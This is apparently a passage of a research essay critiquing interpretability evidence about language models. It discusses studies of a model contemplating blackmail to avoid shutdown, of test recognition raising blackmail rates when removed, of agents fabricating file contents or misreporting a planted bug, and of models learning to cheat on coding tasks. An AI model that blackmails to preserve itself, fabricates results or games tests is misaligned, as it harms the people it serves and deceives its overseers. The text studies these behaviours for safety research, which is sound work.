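In one question, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must work out the result of selling it for 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit, but the model answered a 3% loss. Steering towards the right answer worked fairly well until token 114, where the model wrote "loss". At that token, the right answer's probability dropped sharply and steering success fell to nearly zero. Across all positions in this response, probability and steering success had a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales,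 and the average over the four questions was 0.64.

Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. But the same pattern could appear if the direction had the same influence at every token. Suppose it always adds 2 to the log-odds of the target answer. It would then raise a probability of 0.4 to 0.83, but a probability of 0.01 to only 0.07, which would be hard to notice in ten continuations. A researcher would need to compare log-odds, using many more continuations, to find out whether the direction loses influence after "loss".

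Either explanation matters for attribution. A researcher who intervenes after token 114 may see no change in the answer and dismiss a direction that would have changed the answer if applied earlier. The direction may also partly represent the written answer, because it came from a position near the end of the responses, where the answer had probably already appeared.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained linear probes to predict Llama's whole distribution over answers from the activation at a single token. Probes on Llama's own activations had an error of 0.11, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Probes on the activations of another model, Gemma-2 2B, processing the same text had an error of 0.19, while always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Most of what the probes used could therefore be inferred from the text by another capable model. Llama's activations seem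 to contain some additional information about its own likely answers, although Gemma is also a smaller model and may represent the text less well. The probes can't show whether Llama uses this information.

### A readout of blackmail without blackmail

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a test in which the unchosen candidate is a harmful action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an AI assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens while the model read the prompt, before it wrote anything.

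| Position in the prompt | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | leverage, black(mail), compromise, scandal |
| End of the incriminating email | evidence, confirmed, leaked |
| Announcement of the shutdown | threat, survival, shutdown, preservation |
| Just before the model's reply | leverage, threatening, assassination, murder, solution |

Without any modification, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, 30 for each of six versions of the prompt.

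Gurnee and colleagues interpret the last row as the model considering coercion. The row's position just before the reply and the word "solution" both fit this interpretation. But if every run had the same chance of blackmail, a chance above about 1.7% would have produced at least one case 95% of the time. Blackmail was therefore barely a candidate output for the unmodified model, if at all. The model may still have represented it as an option and rejected it.

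The words may also just reflect comprehension of the emails. Anyone who summarised them accurately would have to recognise that the affair gives the assistant leverage, even if they did not intend to use it. The words "assassination" and "murder" support this explanation, because they are related in meaning to threats but are not obvious options for an assistant that can only send emails. A researcher could test the explanation by giving the model the same emails, but no role in the story, and asking for a summary. If "leverage" ranked just as high, its appearance in the original run would be weak evidence that the model was considering blackmail.

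The concept of "leverage" may also have helped to cause the refusal. A model that declines because blackmail is wrong must represent blackmail, so the concept would be an intermediate step towards declining. Removing it might then produce replies that ignore the affair instead of replies that explicitly reject blackmail. These explanations can all be correct, since the same concept can help the model understand the emails, represent an option and reject it.

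### Removing the recognition of a test

The readout also contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggested that the model recognised the scenario as artificial. Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "benchmark", "simulation" and "mock", and removed their J-lens directions at every token position in the workspace layers.

| | Unmodified | Directions removed |
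|---|---|---|
| Model states in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the removal had made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all thirteen cases falling in the modified group would be about 1 in 10,000. The removal therefore very probably raised the rate of blackmail, and the removed directions were part of the reason the rate was otherwise so low. The model still declined in the large majority of modified runs, now on ethical grounds, so something else also kept the rate low.

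The fall from 71% to 3% does not establish that the model stopped recognising tests, because removing the directions for words such as "scenario" and "simulation" would reduce statements about tests even if the model still recognised one. Removing them also changes the written reasoning that the model then acts on, so the blackmail might result from the missing sentences and not directly from the missing directions.

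The unmodified runs provide some evidence against this. About 52 contained no statement about a test, and none of these led to blackmail. At the modified model's rate of 7%, about four would have. The comparison is rough, because these runs may have come mostly from prompts on which blackmail is unlikely anyway. A better experiment would have the unmodified model continue from reasoning written by the modified model. If blackmail remained just as common, the written reasoning would be enough to explain it.

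The directions may not specifically represent recognition of a test. In the same study, "fake" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had made up. Removing "fake" in the blackmail scenario might therefore weaken the model's general ability to doubt what it reads. A comparison with equally strong directions for other kinds of doubt, such as "rumour" or "unconfirmed", would help to distinguish this effect from a loss of test recognition.

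Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested how well readouts can identify the individual runs in which a model recognises that it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the sign § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. The sign labels each run, and the label depends on what the model is told. A system prompt saying that the interaction was not an evaluation reduced the sign's frequency to below 1% on every dataset where they tried it.

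Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a run with the sign scores higher than a run without it, so 0.5 is chance. Over four datasets, the best of 22 J-lens readouts had a median AUC of 0.717, the version they attribute to Anthropic had 0.531, and the best linear probe had 0.661. They conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The result comes from one specially trained model, which almost never printed the sign in agentic scenarios like the blackmail test, even when told that the scenarios were evaluations. Still, it is a reason not to infer that the model recognised a test in a run because "fake" appeared in one readout.

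The removal also leaves the role of "leverage" undecided, because it changed only the directions for artificiality. But researchers could study that role in the modified model, since the same prompts now sometimes lead to blackmail. They could remove "leverage" and "blackmail" as well, and see whether blackmail occurs in fewer than thirteen cases. If it did, those directions would have contributed to blackmail in the modified model, though their role in the original refusals would need a separate test.

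### An objection that the model does not make

Gurnee and colleagues also forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin with an answer it would not have chosen. They first asked it to choose between pairs of outcomes with no generally accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. When it clearly preferred one, they wrote the opening of a reply that chose the other and let the model continue.

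Immediately after the model was forced to choose the option it did not prefer, "BUT" was strong in the J-lens readout. It was much weaker when the forced option was the preferred one, and also in the model's base version, which had not been trained to act as an assistant. Yet the model argued for the forced option in 88% of cases and ended its reply immediately in 11%. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences.

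The researchers describe "BUT" as an objection that the model doesn't voice. Their controls can be used to test a simpler explanation, that "BUT" is just a likely next word. They forced the model either to state a factual error, such as the wrong capital of a country, or to give a third person an obviously wrong preference, such as having a campaigner against high living costs choose to raise food prices. In these controls the model nearly always corrected itself or ended its reply, and it argued for the forced statement only 3% of the time. If "BUT" simply predicted a correction, it should have been strongest in these controls. Instead it was strongest where the model almost never corrected itself.

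Other words in the readout, such as "false", "despite" and "although", also appeared in the controls, so they seem to accompany conflict in general. "BUT" is more specific to the model's own preferences. The most obvious cause of the argument that followed is the forced text, which had already committed the reply to one side, so it would be wrong to attribute the argument to "BUT". "BUT" could be a by-product of the mismatch, or a competing candidate that makes the argument slightly less likely.

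The experiment only compares readouts, so it can't show which of these roles "BUT" plays. Removing the "BUT" direction after the forced choice could show this. If fewer than 11% of replies then ended immediately, and more argued for the forced option, "BUT" would be a rival. If nothing changed, it would look more like a by-product. Strengthening the direction until the model produced an objection would show that the direction can cause one, but not that it had any effect at its normal strength.

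### What a deception feature responds to

A feature labelled "deception" may be active because the model is deceiving someone, because it could deceive someone, or because the text is about deception. The table shows how these possibilities differ in a constructed case where an agent must download a file and report on it.

| Situation | Tracks the topic | Tracks an available act | Tracks the act performed |
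|---|---|---|---|
| The agent summarises a news story about forged receipts | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| The download fails and the agent says so | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| The download fails and the agent invents the file's contents | Inactive | Active | Active |
| The download succeeds and the agent says so | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

A study that compares only the last two rows can't tell whether a feature represents the act or the opportunity for it. If the failed download comes with an instruction to keep the failure secret, the topic changes too.

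Even with all four rows, a researcher must decide which outputs count as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They illustrate the difficulty with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Watching how it behaves with a sceptical owner would help distinguish these explanations.

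Similar doubts apply to language models. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a deceptive character without trying to mislead anyone. A prompt may also change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its usual answers may not be a lie. Smith and colleagues recommend placing the model in closely related scenarios that vary what it or its audience believes. Their argument is about whether outputs are labelled correctly. Even perfect labels would leave the problem of unchosen candidates, because a detector could respond whenever deception was a likely option, including in runs where the model was honest.

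Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, defined deception broadly. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret key, told it that the key "needs to stay hidden", and then had a user ask for it. They counted a reply as deceptive if it didn't reveal the key, although a model that openly declines to share a secret isn't misleading anyone.

They looked for features by tracing an attribution graph from prompt words such as "hidden" and "confidential" to the output and noting features related to secrecy or negation. They kept a feature if changing it reversed the model's behaviour, then tested the ten that occurred most often.

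| Change to the ten features | Key withheld before, revealed after | Key revealed before, withheld after |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | 50% | 21% |
| Pushed in the opposite direction | 100% | 0% |

The effects are causal and were larger than those of random groups from the other features on the list. But the changes to the features were extreme. Strengthening a feature set it to six times its original activation, and the opposite change set it to minus four times, far beyond removing it. The 50% figure is also hard to reconcile with a deception feature, since strengthening one shouldn't make the model reveal the key. A likely explanation is that such large changes disrupt the reply.

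Since the search began from words about secrecy, the features may represent the instruction to keep the key hidden. They would then be an intermediate step towards withholding it, but the label "deception" would be wrong. To test this, a researcher could use one prompt that mentions a hidden key but tells the model to share it, and another that forbids sharing the key but contains no words about secrecy. Features that represent the topic of secrecy should be active only for the first prompt, and features that represent withholding only for the second.

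Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of one model by counting words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in J-lens readouts at the start of replies to 40 ordinary coding requests. The original version's readouts contained almost none of these words. A version trained on documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks had many, before any reinforcement learning on such tasks. The number rose further after that reinforcement learning, by which point the model had learned to cheat, and fell somewhat after safety training.

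The increase after reinforcement learning suggests that the words are connected with a tendency to cheat. But half the prompts offered no test to cheat on, and much of the signal appeared when the model had only read about cheating. So the words don't show that the model was cheating, or about to cheat, in a particular reply. Training another version on documents that describe the same tricks but say the model avoids them would help separate knowledge of cheating from a tendency to cheat.

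In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing an opportunity to deceive with the act. They gave agents based on Qwen3-14B tasks with a broken tool or a missing file. Some agents reported the problem, and others guessed or made something up. To predict deception before it happened, the researchers trained a detector on 1,500 runs, half of them honest, using only activations from before the first step that revealed the outcome.

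On 500 new runs, the detector had an AUC of 0.894 when it used every step before the revealing one, and 0.904 when it ignored the last seven of those steps. The average AUC was 0.512, close to chance, with only the first step of a run, and 0.800 with the first ten. The opening of the task therefore doesn't seem to predict the outcome, although Li and colleagues did not retrain the detectors for these shorter stretches.

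The agents had the opportunity to deceive in both the honest and the deceptive runs, so a feature for the opportunity alone could not produce these results. But the agents used greedy decoding, so repeating a task should reproduce the same run. The honest and deceptive runs must therefore come from different tasks, and anything that distinguishes those tasks could help the detector. For example, an agent that has already failed five times may be easy to identify and also more likely to invent a result. The training discouraged the detector from using differences between the five types of task, but not differences within a type. Training another model to predict the outcome from the text alone, as Zur and colleagues did with Gemma, would show how much the agent's activations add.

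They also steered the runs that the detector flagged, using the average difference between honest and deceptive activations.

| Original outcome of flagged runs | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (216) | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest (48) | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Steering with the direction clearly can change what the agent does, mostly towards honesty. But 27% of the honest runs became deceptive, so some of the changes may have happened because the agent's choice was nearly even and any disturbance could change it. Steering with random directions of the same size would show how many changes happened for this reason. The researchers say that their labels record behaviour, not intent, and that isolating the mechanism requires more targeted interventions.

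**Reports of consciousness.** In Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, the disputed output is the word "yes". They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. They also changed the strength of features with labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "the assistant is actively roleplaying". The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed a few of these features, and in 16% when they amplified them.

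Berg and colleagues argue that if the features represent deception, the result suggests that the model's denials are closer to role-play than its claims are, though they don't claim that current models are conscious. To support their argument, they report that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This compares the two changes only with each other, so the whole gap may come from amplification damaging the answers. Neither change produced claims of experience after the control prompts, which rules out a simple tendency to claim consciousness everywhere.

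However, "yes" and "no" were both candidates, and the features may have made one more likely than the other for a reason other than honesty. One of the labels concerns "concealing artificial nature", which is close to the topic of the question. Asking the opposite question, whether the model lacks experience, would show whether suppression favours the claim to have experience or only the word "yes". Questions about other trained statements, such as the model's name or maker, would test whether suppression just weakens what training taught it to say about itself. To explain an unmodified "no", a researcher would need to know how active the features were in that run and what the model answers when they are set to zero.

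### Words for an unspoken reason

A feature tied to text that a model never writes can still be a cause of its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 partial transcripts of tasks, each followed by a request to reflect, and trained it only to produce reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it on other transcripts without asking it to reflect.

In one test, the model must write a progress report after an agent has failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. A grader scored the reports for dishonesty, from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Before the trained model began the report, its readouts contained more words such as "ethical" and "honestly", although it wrote no reflection.

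| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 176 ethics-related directions removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The removal reversed most of the improvement and had no effect on the model before training, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The model could have given the reflection if asked, and the concepts behind it made the actual report more honest. The result was less clear in a second test, on role-plays with hidden deceptive instructions. Removing 63 such directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the effect may be unrelated to the training.

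### Comparing runs from the same context

For an audit, the practical rule is to compare runs from the same context where the behaviour occurred with runs where it did not, and then intervene. Suppose an agent's download has just failed, and an auditor samples 200 reports from that point. In 170 the agent admits the failure, and in 30 it invents the file's contents. A feature labelled "fabrication" is active just before the report begins.

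The feature may explain why the rate is 15% rather than, say, 4%, but not why these 30 runs differed from the rest. An auditor who saw only one of the honest reports might have concluded that the agent was concealing a fabrication, but the resampling shows that fabrication was only an unchosen candidate in that run.

If the feature becomes stronger in the 30 fabricated reports after they diverge from the others, it may be responding to what the agent has already written, which now includes an invented file. To check, the auditor can give the model the same sentences as a quotation from someone else. If the feature is just as strong, its strength in the original runs is poor evidence of a decision to fabricate.

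The auditor should remove the feature at the shared point, before any report has begun, sample another 200 reports, and repeat this with controls for ablation, such as random changes of equal size. If fabrications fall from 30 to 8 with the feature removed but stay near 30 with the random changes, the feature made fabrication more likely. If they stay near 30 in both cases, the feature may be a by-product at that point, or another feature may have compensated. The auditor should also count refusals and incoherent replies, because fabrications can become rarer without honest reports becoming more common.

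Detecting rare behaviour takes many samples. A behaviour that occurs in 10% of runs will be absent from a set of 30 about 4% of the time, and an auditor who stopped there could wrongly conclude that the model never produces it. If the behaviour never occurs, as with blackmail in the unmodified Sonnet 4.5, the auditor has no examples of it to compare with the other runs. The auditor can then vary the prompt or the activations until both outcomes appear, but the resulting attribution applies to the altered conditions and still has to be tested in the original ones.
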